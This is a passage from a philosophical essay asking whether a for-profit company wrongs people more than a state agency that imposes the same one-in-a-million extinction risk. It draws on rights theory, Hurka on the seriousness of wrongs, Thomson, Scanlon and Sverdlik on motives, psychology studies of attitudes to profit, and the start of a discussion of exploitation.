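# Does private profit make it worse to impose a catastrophic risk on others?

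## The question and the concepts it needs

The ethics of risk is the part of moral philosophy concerned with when one party may expose others to a chance of harm. Its usual examples are small, such as a driver on a village road or a factory owner with a dangerous machine. But a few projects carry a slight chance of killing a very large number of people, and both governments and private companies can run them. When a company runs one, its owners hope to make money, and it is natural to think that this makes the risk worse to impose. The question is whether it does and, if so, what about acting for profit makes it worse.

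### The matched cases

Suppose that a company runs a project with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone alive, about 8 billion people. Now suppose that a state agency runs the project instead, with the same chance of the same catastrophe. The public benefit is also the same (cheap energy, say), but the company's owners make a profit and nobody makes one from the agency's project. These are the matched cases. In each of them the expected number of deaths is the number of people multiplied by the probability:

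8,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 8,000

The supposition has a precedent. Physicists on the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bomb, had to ask whether a test might ignite the atmosphere. The arithmetic comes from Häggström's *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), which applies it to the release of a new AI model. He calls 8,000 "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on", but he does not treat the figure as decisive. Multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss is the kind of reasoning found in Pascal's Wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward should govern how one lives. Decision theorists still dispute whether such reasoning is sound. That dispute does not affect the comparison between company and agency, because 8,000 expected deaths carry the same weight in both cases, whatever weight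 they should carry.

A utilitarian judges acts by the total good they can be expected to produce. The expected harm and the public benefit are the same in both cases, but the profit also benefits the company's owners, so a utilitarian would judge the company's act very slightly better, leaving aside what its example might encourage others to do. Anyone who thinks the company's act is worse needs a reason that doesn't depend on the total expected good.

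### The right not to be put at risk

A risk imposition is an act that raises the chance of harm to other people, whether or not the harm follows. The exposed are the people who bear the risk. Judging such acts only by their outcomes gives odd results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) gives the example of a bridge that has a 50% chance of collapsing under one very heavy transport unless someone reinforces it first. Nobody does, and the transport gets across. If only the actual outcome counts, the decision not to reinforce the bridge was right, which hardly anyone would accept. Similarly, when a project imposes a one-in-a-million risk of harm and no harm follows, the exposed may still have a complaint.

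Robert Nozick asked what sort of complaint in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). If killing someone violates a right, how small a chance of killing them violates it as well? The strictest answer is that any chance does. On that view, if A has a right that B not kill A, then A also has a right that B do nothing to make A's death more likely, and B may not drive a car in the town where A lives. Hardly any activity would survive. Wolff, in *Risk, Fear, Blame, Shame and the Regulation of Public Safety*, points out that even a perfectly serviced machine might malfunction, and that a speed limit of 10 miles an hour would all but end fatal road accidents, though nobody would take the proposal seriously. Philosophers call this difficulty the problem of paralysis. (Mogensen and MacAskill (2021), in *The paralysis argument*, raise a different difficulty under a similar name, about the unforeseeable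 effects of everyday acts in the distant future.)

Requiring consent from everyone a project might harm does not remove the problem, because it gives each person a veto. Häggström accepts that such a veto would in effect prohibit projects that affect many people.

One way out is to set a probability below which a risk violates no right. Nozick found this hard to believe, because the rights tradition he had in mind treats even the theft of a penny or a pin as a violation. That tradition sets no minimum size for certain harms, so a minimum probability for merely possible harms looks arbitrary.

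The other way out is to keep the right and deny that it is absolute. In *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, McCarthy (1997) defends the Risk Thesis, that people have a right that others not impose risks of harm on them. He argues that the thesis seems paralysing only to those who think no right may ever be infringed. Suppose that while I am away on holiday, my neighbour suddenly needs a little of a drug I own to stay alive. He may take it, but he owes me compensation afterwards, and the best explanation of the debt is that he permissibly infringed my right. McCarthy takes from Judith Thomson the idea that an infringement is permissible when the good it does sufficiently outweighs the burden on the right-holder. He measures the burden of a risk by multiplying the harm by its probability, so a 0.1 chance of a ten-unit harm counts the same as a certain one-unit harm. On this view, a country drive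 needs very little good to justify it, speeding needs a good deal more (a critically injured passenger, perhaps), and no ordinary benefit could justify exposing someone to high levels of radiation.

On this view the right not to be exposed to risk is a prima facie right, one that holds unless something overrides it. Imposing a risk is then a pro tanto wrong, meaning that there is a moral reason against it, which stronger reasons may outweigh. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also favours a prima facie right, and calls the remaining problem of working out when the right gives way the "exemption problem". But *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016) finds serious practical problems both with thresholds and with the claim that every infringement creates a duty to compensate. It concludes that paralysis "seems fatal" to the right unless someone can give an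 adequate account of the threshold.

Whether the matched cases pass on McCarthy's scale depends on whether burdens add up across people. McCarthy calls it clearly permissible for a man to drive in the country every Sunday for pleasure, though this imposes a one-in-a-million risk of death on Jones, who lives near the road. Each of the 8 billion people in the matched cases bears the same risk. If the good has to outweigh only the burden on each person taken singly, the project passes easily. If the burdens add up, the good has to outweigh the equivalent of 8,000 deaths, and a cheaper electricity bill may not be enough.

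McCarthy's account of permissible infringements rests partly on compensation, which nobody could pay or receive if everyone were dead. *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint* proposes that it is wrong to risk harm beyond what anyone could realistically repair. Risking extinction would fail any test of that kind, whoever imposed the risk.

None of this distinguishes the agency from the company. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy*, Nozick's rights constrain political and legal institutions as well as individuals and groups, so belonging to a state does not exempt an organisation from them. If anything, one rights-based approach might favour the company. Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, weighs the rights of those who impose risks as well as the rights of those exposed to them. Owners might claim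 a liberty to trade, but an agency has no such liberty of its own to be weighed.

### Three senses of "worse"

Someone who says that the company's act is worse may mean that it is impermissible and the agency's is not. They may mean that both acts are impermissible and the company's is more seriously wrong. Or they may mean that the company, or the people who run it, deserve more blame. Any one of these claims can be true without the others, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others.

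An act is either permissible or not, but some wrong acts are more serious than others. Hurka (2019), in *More Seriously Wrong, More Importantly Right*, draws a comparison with height. People who are six feet one and six feet ten are both over six feet tall, but the second is over by much more. Similarly, murder and breaking a lunch promise are both wrong, but murder is much more seriously wrong.

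An aggravating factor makes an already wrong act more seriously wrong, or its agent more blameworthy. Profit could therefore be an aggravating factor only if imposing the risk was already wrong. Profit might also make a borderline risk impermissible. That claim about permissibility would need its own argument, since a factor may make a wrong act worse without being able to make an act wrong.

The seriousness of a wrong act can be measured in more than one way when the act also does good. Suppose, as Hurka does, that killing an innocent person is permissible only if it saves at least twenty lives, and that a doctor kills one person and uses the organs to save five. If seriousness depends only on the strength of the duty breached, the killing is as bad as failing to save twenty people. If it depends on the gap between that duty and the good done, the killing is as bad as failing to save fifteen.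 For breaches of duties such as the duty not to kill, Hurka prefers a mixture of the two measures, which gives seventeen and a half if they are weighted equally. He also regards the gap measure alone as defensible.

By these measures, the company's wrong in the matched cases is no more serious than the agency's, which is awkward for the critic of profit. Both have the same duty not to expose people, and both provide the same public benefit. If the owners' profit counts as good done, the gap shrinks and the company's wrong is slightly less serious than the agency's; otherwise the two wrongs are equally serious. For the company's wrong to be more serious, acting for profit would have to involve a further breach, such as exploitation (taking unfair advantage of someone for one's own benefit), make the original duty more stringent, or deprive the company of a justification that the agency has.

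Blame depends on more than how seriously wrong an act is. Hurka notes that, on many views, a person who kills from sadistic hatred is more blameworthy than one who kills from excessive anger at injustice, and that ignorance or duress can also alter the blame. To separate blame from seriousness, he imagines several doctors who all kill "only in order to get paid", though some save more lives by it than others. He finds that the killings still differ in how seriously wrong they are, even though the motive is the same.

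Public anger is a weak guide here. Wolff contrasts a train derailed by faulty track maintenance with one derailed by a car that burst a tyre and broke through the fence. The two accidents may be equally probable and kill the same number of people, but people blame the railway far more for the first. Wolff is describing how people respond to risk, and he takes no view on whether safety policy should follow their responses. People might well be angrier with the company than with the agency, but that would not show that the company had wronged them more.

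### What "for profit" may mean

The company in the matched cases differs from the agency in more than its finances. The company seeks profit, while the agency pursues a public purpose, meaning an aim that serves the members of a community generally. Part of the company's gains goes to private owners, while the risk falls on everyone. The company also lacks public authority, which is the standing to decide for others without each person's consent. States claim this authority, but companies ordinarily do not have it.

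Writers on risk recognise that all of these can matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the intentions behind a risk, and how risks and benefits are distributed, among the morally relevant properties that probability and severity leave out. Sven Ove Hansson bases a test of acceptable risk on that distribution. Häggström objects to AI companies that go ahead without "democratically legitimate collective consent". His objection is about authority, so it would apply even to a company that made no money.

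The matched cases differ in motive, gains and authority all at once, so comparing them cannot show which of these factors accounts for any moral difference between them. Four variants help because each differs from either the company or the agency in only one respect.

| Case | Seeks a profit? | Private owners gain? | Public authority? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company | Yes | Yes | No |
| The state agency | No | No | Yes |
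| Profit sought but not made | Yes | No | No |
| Profit made but not sought | No | Yes | No |
| Charity without authority | No | No | No |
| State agency that sells at a profit | Yes, for the treasury | No | Yes |

*Profit sought but not made.* The company exposes everyone to the risk and then goes bankrupt. If it seems to have acted just as badly as a company that got rich, the owners' profits are not what made the act bad. But when the company acted, its owners had a chance of profit, and chances of gain, like chances of harm, can be unfairly divided. A case without this complication is a company whose project could never have made a profit, although its founders believed it would.

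*Profit made but not sought.* Suppose a group of engineers who own their firm run the project only to bring cheap power to poor regions, and a patent makes them rich by accident. They have no greedy motive, but the division is still unequal. A critic who forgives them was objecting to the motive, while one who thinks they should give up the money, or share it with the people exposed to the risk, was objecting at least partly to the division.

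The charity variant is probably the one that people who object to private profit most need to consider. The charity has no owners and seeks nothing for itself, but nobody authorised it to gamble with 8 billion lives. If its gamble seems as bad as the company's, then the company seemed worse than the agency largely because it lacked authority, rather than because it sought profit.

When *the agency sells at a profit*, it charges more for the energy than it costs and pays the surplus into the treasury. It has a financial motive, but no one gains privately and a public authority still makes the decision. If this seems no worse than the original agency case, then seeking money is not objectionable in itself, and the objection to the company must concern who the money is for or who made the decision.

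A selfish motive is different from an intention to harm, though the two are easy to confuse. McCarthy imagines that the Sunday driver instead points a gun at Jones, with one bullet in its million chambers, and enjoys pulling the trigger exactly as much as he enjoys the drive. The risk and the benefit are the same in both cases, yet many people would allow the drive and forbid the Russian roulette. McCarthy suspects that they are responding to the difference between intending a bad outcome and merely foreseeing it, and he thinks a theory of rights can accommodate that difference. So equal risk and equal benefit may not settle whether an act is permissible. But neither the company nor the agency intends anyone's death, and the company's profit depends on the catastrophe not happening, so a case against the profit motive needs some other basis.

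### Whether companies take larger risks

The matched cases deliberately leave out a familiar complaint against profit, that people who seek it cut corners. This may be true of many companies, but it is an empirical claim and the evidence is mixed. Wolff observes that firms often spend more on safety than the rules require, either because they think it right or because an accident would ruin their reputation, and that in air travel no operator can risk looking less safe than its competitors. Other firms underspend, depending on how willing they are to risk harm, legal liability and bankruptcy.

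Where the complaint is true, the risk is larger. A company that doubled the chance of catastrophe to save money would impose 16,000 expected deaths instead of 8,000, and that would be worse because more people could be expected to die. An agency that doubled the chance out of haste or national pride would do the same. A company that earns money each time also has a reason to run the project again, and a hundred runs at one in a million each add up to a risk of roughly one in ten thousand. This gives a regulator grounds to watch profit-seeking operators more closely, but it does not show that a company wrongs people more than an agency that imposes an equal risk.

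## Whether a profit motive makes the same act worse

Some people will feel that the company in the matched cases did something worse than the agency, because it risked other people's lives for money. They may object to the motive itself, regardless of who ends up with the money or who had the right to decide.

### The argument from disrespect

The argument against the motive has three premises:

1. A company that imposes a risk for profit treats other people's safety as something to trade for money.
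2. Treating people's safety in this way expresses disrespect for them.
3. Disrespect makes an already wrong act more seriously wrong.

If all three are true, and the company and the agency both act wrongly, the company's wrong is more serious.

People often illustrate the first premise with the Ford Pinto, a car with a vulnerable fuel tank. Simons, in *Negligence*, retells the popular version of the story. The manufacturer works out that strengthening the tanks of 12.5 million vehicles, at $11 each, would prevent 180 deaths, 180 serious burn injuries and 2,100 burned vehicles. It values a death at $200,000, an injury at $67,000 and a vehicle at $700, and compares the cost of the repair with the cost of the accidents:

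12,500,000 × $11 = $137.5 million

(180 × $200,000) + (180 × $67,000) + (2,100 × $700) ≈ $49.5 million

In one version of the Ford Pinto case, the manufacturer leaves the fuel tanks alone because repairing them would cost more than the value placed on the lives it would save. Simons calls this version mythical. Ford did not rely on that comparison when it decided against the repair, and the figures covered all cars sold in the United States in a typical year, not only the Pinto. The low value for a life came from a federal agency.

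That last correction creates a problem for the first premise. A state agency has a budget too, and has to decide how much to spend on preventing each death. If it turns down an expensive safety measure and spends the money on schools, it has also traded safety for money. The premise separates the company from the agency only if it is about trading other people's safety for one's *own* money. Not every company that seeks profit does that. One might first ask whether the public benefit justifies the risk, and only then whether the project will make money. A company that asks only the second question does trade other people's safety for its own money.

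In the second premise, "expresses" could mean that an act tells people they matter less than others, as when a shopkeeper pointedly serves them last, or that it comes from a disrespectful attitude, whether or not anyone can tell. The company isn't sending a message to the people it exposes, and would probably prefer them not to think about its profits. So the premise has to mean that the company fails to give their lives proper weight. But an agency can fail in the same way. In *Self-Defense*, Thomson (1991) imagines someone who flees a gunman across a narrow bridge and topples the man already on it. The person fleeing behaves as if the man "were not there at all", and Thomson thinks this shows no less disrespect than using him as a shield would. An official who never thinks about the people near a reactor treats them in much the same way, although the official doesn't profit from the risk.

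The third premise is plausible for at least some acts. Lillehammer (2010), in *Scanlon on Intention and Permissibility*, gives the example of someone who asks for your papers simply because they enjoy the display of power. Asking for papers may not be wrong in principle, but you could reasonably think it wrong in this case, partly because of the reason behind it. If a disrespectful reason can make a harmless request wrong, perhaps it can also make a dangerous act worse. The main dispute is over whether reasons have this kind of effect.

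### Thomson and Scanlon on motives

Thomson thinks that an agent's intentions have no bearing on what the agent may do. She imagines a wartime pilot who asks whether he may bomb a munitions factory near a children's hospital. She thinks it would be very odd to reply that he may if he intends to destroy the factory, but not if he intends to kill the children and terrorise the enemy, when the same bombs would fall in the same place, and that he should not have to decide by "looking inward" to examine his intentions.

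In another of Thomson's cases, Alfred wants his dying wife to die sooner. He buys what he believes is poison, but it is the only cure for her illness. Thomson says he may surely give it to her, because she needs it to live. He would be gravely at fault for giving it with that intention, but his fault is no reason for her to go without the medicine. Thomson adds that it makes no difference whether he hopes to inherit her estate or to send her to heaven early, so her view applies to greed. She concludes that whether someone is at fault for an act has no bearing on whether the act is permissible. People can do wrong without being at fault, and can be at fault for doing something permissible.

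Suppose the company's directors ask an adviser whether they may run the project. On Thomson's view, the adviser should consider how likely the catastrophe is, how many people it would kill and how much good the project would do, but not whether the directors hope to get rich. If the project is impermissible, a more public-spirited motive would not make it permissible.

Scanlon (2008), in *Moral Dimensions*, reaches a similar view by separating whether a person may perform an action from whether they took the right things into account when deciding. As Lillehammer explains, if I break a promise for selfish reasons, my act is normally wrong because I had promised. My selfishness is grounds only for criticizing "the way I went about deciding". Scanlon says that an agent's reasons affect an action's *meaning*, which is the significance, for the agent and for others, of the agent's willingness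 to do it for those reasons. For example, a Mafioso who pays for his dinner just to show off has acted permissibly, since he owed his host only the money, but he has shown the host no respect.

Scanlon bases blame on meaning. In his account, to blame people is to judge that their reasons reveal attitudes that damage their relations with others, and to change one's own attitude towards them accordingly. If people exposed to the risk learn that the directors considered only the share price, they have good reason to stop trusting the directors, even if the project was permissible. Many objections to the profit motive fit easily into this account.

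Scanlon accepts that motives can affect permissibility indirectly. They help predict what people will do, so a company that wants money may be more likely to skip a safety test. It can also be wrong to mislead others about one's motives, as when someone fakes concern for a rich relative's health in hope of an inheritance. A company that won public support by pretending to care only about clean energy would do something similar. But these are objections to extra risk and deception, and an agency could also be responsible for either.

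Other philosophers think that intentions matter more than this. McMahan (2009), in *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War*, admits that his side had probably become a minority over the previous forty years. He replies to Thomson that people usually have no settled intentions to inspect until they have worked out what is permissible. But a pilot who already wants to kill the children can sensibly ask whether he may drop the bombs *for that reason*, and McMahan thinks he may not. He also discusses Warren Quinn's suggestion that people have a stronger right against harms that others intend than against those they merely foresee. If Quinn is right, a bad intention makes the violation of a right more objectionable.

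Frances Kamm objects that the bomber's victims have no right that he act for a good reason, because his reason doesn't change how the bombs affect them. McMahan answers with a case in which an enemy is about to murder someone, and saving the victim would leave you with several broken bones. You may refuse to save him. If you instead shot him yourself at the moment the enemy would have killed him, so that surgeons could use his organs, he would be no worse off. Yet most people think he has a right that you not do this. McMahan infers that a right can depend on facts about the agent that make no difference to the victim's fate.

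McMahan's argument is serious, but it concerns people who intend harm, and the company's directors intend none. Someone could accept everything McMahan says about the bomber and still think the directors' hopes of getting rich are irrelevant.

Lillehammer's main objection to Scanlon comes closer. Imagine that I tell your friends, in front of you, that the judges threw you out of a talent competition in disgust. The story is true, and I tell it only to humiliate you. Lillehammer thinks my act may be wrong because of my reason for doing it, since that reason is part of what makes it an act of humiliation. Scanlon could look for a more basic wrong, such as taking advantage of your vulnerability, but Lillehammer sees no need for one. I find that convincing for humiliation, but risk is different. My story would only be tactless if I didn't intend to humiliate you, whereas the energy project would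 expose the same people to the same chance of death even if nobody were doing it for profit.

Simons describes two drivers. Amy speeds to hospital with a child who she reasonably believes needs emergency care. Beatrice speeds to a business meeting because missing it would delay a new health delivery system, and several people might die as a result. Amy seems justified and Beatrice does not, although Beatrice may save more people. Simons takes this to suggest that the amount of good a risk does is not all that counts. The difference between the drivers need not be one of motive, though it might seem to be. A private ambulance driver who cares only about her fee would seem just as justified as Amy in speeding to hospital with the same child. The child's immediate need for a doctor probably justifies the risk, whatever the driver wants.

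### Sverdlik's reply

Steven Sverdlik argues in *Motive and Rightness* (2011) that motives sometimes determine whether an act is right or wrong. Pendergraft, in a review also titled *Motive and Rightness*, quotes his definition of a motive as the agent's ultimate desire that explains why an action occurs "or some feature of it". For example, refusing to shake someone's hand is usually permissible, but it may be wrong if the motive is racism. Sverdlik's thesis is modest, because a single example would prove it. Pendergraft includes the desire for money, along with malice and racism, among the motives that seem able to change whether an act is right or wrong.

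Sverdlik defends the thesis as a consequentialist, someone who judges acts by the value of their consequences. This is surprising, because John Stuart Mill, the best-known consequentialist, held that a man who saves someone from drowning does right "whether his motive be duty or the hope of being paid for his trouble". On one reading of Mill, a motive comes before the act, so it cannot be one of the act's consequences. Sverdlik replies in *Consequentialism, Moral Motivation and the Deontic Relevance of Motives* that motives continue to guide an act after it begins. Someone driving to a concert will drive differently if she thinks she is late. People also care why others act as they do, so the same act can please or hurt them depending on its motive.

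His example is two teenagers who visit their grandmother. One enjoys playing cards with her, so the visit gives each of them 10 units of happiness, for a total of 20. If she stays away, she gets 10 units from doing something else and her grandmother loses 5, for a total of 5. The other teenager visits only from a sense of duty and can't hide her boredom, so she and her grandmother each lose 5 units, for a total of −10. If she stays away, the total is again 5. A utilitarian should therefore say that the first teenager is right to visit and the second is wrong to, because their motives change how much happiness the visit produces.

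This is a good reply to Mill, but it does little to support the view that the company is worse than the agency. A profit motive might well change how carefully a company handles a risk, but in the matched cases the risk is the same, so the only remaining difference is how people react. The people exposed may be more upset at being put at risk for money, and with 8 billion of them even mild resentment would add up, but only if they found out. Pendergraft points out that, on Sverdlik's account, a racist motive cannot make an act wrong if the agent conceals it perfectly, and Sverdlik admits that this is a drawback. Similarly, a company that hid its greed perfectly would be no worse than the agency, but an openly greedy one would be worse. Most people who object to the profit motive would not want to judge the company less harshly for hiding it.

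Pendergraft also questions Sverdlik's claim that a desire for money might make consensual sex wrong. If both the sex and the desire are morally neutral, it would take "moral alchemy" to make something wrong out of them. This objection is weaker here, because exposing 8 billion people to a risk of death is not morally neutral. But it is still unclear why adding a neutral desire to a bad act should make the act worse.

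A consequentialist could say instead that some motives are good or bad in themselves. Sverdlik finds this less plausible, but he gives an example of how it would work. Suppose an act produces 10 units of value and the alternative produces 12. Someone who performs the act from self-interest should have chosen the alternative. But if someone performs it from a motive worth 3 units, such as a love of doing right, the total is 13 and the act is right. Self-interest has zero value in this example. If we applied it to the matched cases, the company would lose nothing for seeking profit, but the agency would gain something if its staff acted from a love of the public good.

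*Motive and right action* (van Zyl, 2010) gives a more general reason to doubt Sverdlik's thesis. It examines several cases in which a change of motive alone seems to make a right act wrong, and finds another explanation for each. At least three other things could explain why the company's act seems worse: the company may take larger risks, deceive people, or upset them.

### Worse without being impermissible

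Thomson's pilot case is an objection to the claim that motives affect what people *may* do. The third premise of the argument from disrespect is only that disrespect makes wrong acts worse, which it might do in two ways.

The first is to count disrespect as an extra burden on the people exposed to the risk. Suppose a project needs to do 100 units of good to justify its risk, and disrespect raises that to 105. Then a project that does 102 units of good would be permissible for the agency but wrong for the company. This version faces Thomson's objection, because an adviser could tell the directors that they may go ahead as long as they do it for the public's sake.

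The second way is for disrespect to magnify a wrong that already exists. A project that does only 80 units of good falls short by 20, and disrespect might make the company's wrong as serious as a shortfall of 24. A project that does 102 units does not fall short, so there is no wrong to magnify. The adviser can then sensibly tell the directors that they may not run the first project whatever their motives, and that running it for money would be worse. So a motive could, in principle, change how seriously wrong an act is without changing whether it is permissible.

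The Mafioso example suggests why disrespect should count only when the act is already wrong. The Mafioso's bad attitude deprived his host of nothing, because the host got the money he was owed. Likewise, people exposed to a justified risk have received the consideration they could demand, even if those who imposed it were thinking about money. If the risk is not justified, the directors have denied them that consideration and did not care whether they were doing so.

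I doubt that this makes the wrong itself more serious, though. Suppose that the company and the agency both abandon their projects and apologise. The company may have more to apologise for, since its directors should also be sorry for not caring. But they should be sorry for that even if the risk turns out to have been justified, so not caring looks like a separate fault that people can have even when they do nothing wrong. Philosophers say that a right act has moral worth when the agent does it for the right sort of reason. In *Cruel Intentions and Evil Deeds*, Tal and Tierney (2023) call the negative counterpart in wrong acts "moral counterworth" and argue that more than one kind of motivation can affect it. The company's act could therefore have more counterworth than the agency's, even though both violate the same rights to the same degree.

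### Three agents

*The vaccine maker.* A company develops a vaccine purely to make money. The vaccine contains a weakened live virus, which occasionally spreads to people who never agreed to take it and kills about one in a million of them. The vaccine also saves many thousands of lives. Hardly anyone would say that the company should withdraw it, or that selling it would be permissible only if the directors had better motives. This is like Mill's case of the paid rescuer, on a larger scale, and here Thomson and Scanlon seem clearly right.

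To test whether profit makes a wrong worse, we need a case where the company acts wrongly. Suppose it discovers that a batch is contaminated and sells it anyway, because destroying it would be expensive. Now suppose a public laboratory knowingly hands out the same batch to avoid a scandal. The laboratory seems to wrong its patients no less than the company does, because both put their own interests, money in one case and reputation in the other, ahead of other people's lives.

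*The state scientist who wants fame.* A physicist at the agency pushes the energy project through because he wants a Nobel Prize. He has no shares and earns the same salary whatever happens. But he is as willing as any company director to trade other people's safety for his own advantage, so the argument from disrespect applies equally to him. If he seems as bad as the company, the objection is to putting any private advantage ahead of people's lives, not to profit in particular.

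The physicist may even be worse than the company's directors. McMahan notes that everyone accepts some special cases in which intentions affect permissibility, such as when someone has promised to act only with a certain intention. If the physicist swore when he took his post to act only in the public interest, he is also breaking a promise. The directors may have made no such promise to the public.

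A founder wants to bring cheap power to poor countries and also wants to be rich. If either desire alone would have been enough, the project would have gone ahead without the profit motive, and it is hard to see how that motive made it worse. If she needed both, the argument from disrespect requires a way to decide how much greed is too much, and the three premises do not provide one.

On Sverdlik's definition, a motive may explain only some feature of an action. The founder's concern for the poor may explain why the project exists, while her wish to be rich explains why she cancelled a second safety review. Critics can then object to the cancelled review without condemning the whole project. But cancelling the review made the project more dangerous, so hers is no longer one of the matched cases. Making the whole project's permissibility depend on which desire she acts from is less convincing.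 Pendergraft reports Sverdlik's view that, when an agent is aware of two motives and able to act on either, the same act could be wrong from one and permissible from the other. This would mean that the founder may switch on the reactor as long as she acts from concern for the poor.

### How people judge profit-seekers

If arguments don't settle whether the motive matters, the strength of people's intuitions may seem to be some evidence. Psychologists have studied how people judge those who seek profit, but most of their experiments were not about risk.

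In a famous 2003 experiment, Joshua Knobe asked 78 people in a Manhattan park about a company chairman who approves a new programme to increase profits. The chairman hears that the programme will also affect the environment and says that he doesn't care. When the programme harmed the environment, 82% said that he had harmed it intentionally, but when it helped, only 23% said that he had helped it intentionally. People also blamed him a lot for the harm but hardly praised him for the help.

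The chairman wants profit in both versions, so his profit motive doesn't explain why people judged them differently. In a second experiment, Knobe replaced him with an army lieutenant who wants to capture a hill and doesn't care what happens to his soldiers. Similarly, 77% said that the lieutenant intentionally exposed them to enemy fire in one version, but only 30% said that he intentionally moved them out of it in the other. People seem to respond to indifference about harm in a public servant much as they do in a businessman.

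Kip Viscusi's study of mock jurors, published in 2000, is closer to the Pinto story. He gave several hundred people eligible for jury service a case in which a car company had left a dangerous defect in its vehicles. In some versions, the company had first compared the cost of a repair with the value of the lives it would save. Jurors tended to punish companies for making this comparison. Placing a higher value on each life seemed, if anything, to raise the damages, perhaps because it gave jurors a larger number to start from. A company that values lives more highly has presumably shown more concern for them, so the damages did not track disrespect very well. No version involved a public agency, so we can't tell from this study whether people would forgive a state that made the same calculation.

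In seven studies, Bhattacharjee, Dana and Baron (2017, *Anti-Profit Beliefs*) found that Americans tend to see profit as conflicting with the good of society. Bet On It's *The Psychology of People Against Profit* gives figures from an earlier working paper, which may differ from the published ones. Participants rated 40 large American firms for profitability and for value to society. They generally thought the more profitable firms were less valuable, with a correlation of −0.62 (where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). For whole industries, the correlation was −0.67. However, 30% of participants showed the opposite pattern in their ratings of firms.

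Correlations cannot show that profit caused the low ratings, since people may instead dislike what some profitable firms do. So the researchers also described imaginary organisations, such as one that collects donated blood plasma and sells it to hospitals, and varied only whether they called each one a "for-profit corporation" or a "non-profit organization". Participants saw the organisations as less valuable to society when they had the for-profit label. In the published version, participants also thought that organisations with that label did more harm. Of these experiments, this is the closest to the matched cases, but the researchers did not tell participants that the harm was the same.

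Newman and Cain (2014), in *Tainted Altruism*, found that people can judge someone who does good for selfish reasons more harshly than someone who does no good at all. In their first experiment, 162 adults read about a man who volunteers at a woman's workplace to win her affection. On a nine-point scale, people rated his morality 4.75 if she worked at a homeless shelter and 5.62 if she worked at a coffee shop. But a separate group who read both stories rated him about the same in each (5.11 and 5.33).

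In the second experiment, 93 people chose between two fundraisers. One ran a for-profit firm that usually raised more money but took more for itself. Participants who imagined running a charity would give up an average of $173,470 to avoid hiring him. Those who imagined running a corporation would give up only $59,090, and they rated him as more moral, although his profits were the same. So participants objected to profit more when it was mixed with charity.

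Newman and Cain think people's judgments depend on what they compare the act with. Someone who profits from charity makes people think of a person who would have done it for nothing, while someone who is merely selfish does not. In a third experiment, 145 people read about a businessman who, to attract customers, either gave millions to charity or spent them on advertising. They rated him slightly lower when he gave to charity (5.70 against 6.34, a difference just short of statistical significance). When the researchers pointed out what else he could have done with the money, the charitable businessman scored higher (6.53 against 5.49).

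Later research suggests that such attitudes affect what people do with their money. Nonprofit Quarterly (2017) describes a study in which people gave 40% less to a literacy organisation when they believed it was a for-profit venture with a social mission. In related work by the same researchers, most people chose to buy a notepad from a for-profit seller after hearing that the non-profit one spent excessively. This suggests that they cared partly about whether their money would do any good, and had been using the non-profit label as a rough guide to this.

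### Prejudice or a sign of carelessness

One could take these results to show that the intuition against the company is a prejudice, because it can change with a label and disappear when people see two cases side by side. If people judged risky projects the way Newman and Cain's participants judged their cases, they might condemn a company that endangered everyone to supply cheap medicine more than one that did so to make a video game. That would be absurd, since the medicine at least does some good.

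But a more charitable explanation is that people may be using profit as a sign that a company will be careless or harmful, much as Scanlon allows that a motive may help to predict what someone will do. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Their participants thought that for-profit organisations did more harm, and thought less badly of profit after being prompted to consider the long-run incentives it creates. Prompting them to think about the short run made no difference, perhaps because they were already doing so. Erasmus University Rotterdam's *Why people distrust companies that make profit* says people assume that selfish intentions lead to bad outcomes. Jones's (2015) first study is also compatible with this explanation. It found that people who cared more about avoiding harm had a lower opinion of the ethics of a company that put shareholders' profits ahead of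 avoiding harm to a community.

It can be sensible to treat profit as a sign of danger when nobody knows how large the risk is. People who live near a chemical plant can't inspect its valves, but they may know that its owners save money by neglecting them. Profit is a less reliable sign than many people think, since the participants seem to have overlooked how it rewards firms for serving the public. In the matched cases, it adds no information about the danger, because we already know that the risks are equal. If people still feel that the company is worse, they may not have fully taken in that its project is no more dangerous, since most of us have little practice imagining a greedy company that is just as careful as a public laboratory.

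This weakens the intuition as evidence, but it does not prove that the motive is irrelevant, because a belief can be true even if people usually hold it for a bad reason. A better experiment would describe the same one-in-a-million risk to every participant, check that they believed the figure, and vary only whether the person in charge wanted money, fame or the public good. It would ask separately whether the act was permissible, how wrong it was and how much blame the person deserved. I expect participants would blame the profit-seeker more than the public-spirited official, and about as much as the scientist who wanted a Nobel Prize.

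## Whether people exposed to a risk are exploited

Even if greed does not make the company's act worse, the company may have exploited the people it endangered. This is a natural accusation against anyone who gets rich by putting others in danger, and it does not obviously depend on what the directors wanted.

### What exploitation is

Exploitation means taking unfair advantage of someone for one's own benefit, but taking advantage of someone is not always unfair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) gives the example of a chess player exploiting a weakness in her opponent's defence, which nobody condemns.

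The exploiter also has to gain something. Senior doctors who insult medical students abuse them but don't exploit them, because nobody gains from the insults. A hospital that works its interns long hours at low pay may well exploit them, because the hospital or its patients gain from the work. Exploitation is therefore one kind of wrong, and others can be just as serious.

Harmful exploitation, such as slavery, leaves the victim worse off than if the exploiter had left her alone. Exploitation can also be mutually beneficial. If a trader charges a hiker lost in the desert $1,000 for a bottle of water that saves her life, she is better off than if he had never come along, though worse off than if he had charged a fair price.

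It is hard to say what makes the trader's price unfair. He seems to exploit the hiker even though his share of the gains is small. If she values her life at $1 million and the bottle is worth almost nothing to him, she gains about $999,000 from the sale, or 99.9% of the total, and he gains about $1,000. So a company that keeps only a small part of the value of its cheap energy can't show that it isn't exploiting the public just by pointing to the size of the public's share.

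Exploitation can also be transactional or structural. It is transactional when a particular dealing, such as the sale of the water, is unfair. It is structural when the rules of an economy or institution let one group gain unfairly at another's expense, as Karl Marx thought the rules of capitalism did. Someone who accuses the company of exploitation may mean that this project exploits people, or that any economy that lets owners endanger everyone for money does. The matched cases compare two particular acts, so they mainly test the accusation against this project.

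### Theories made for bargains

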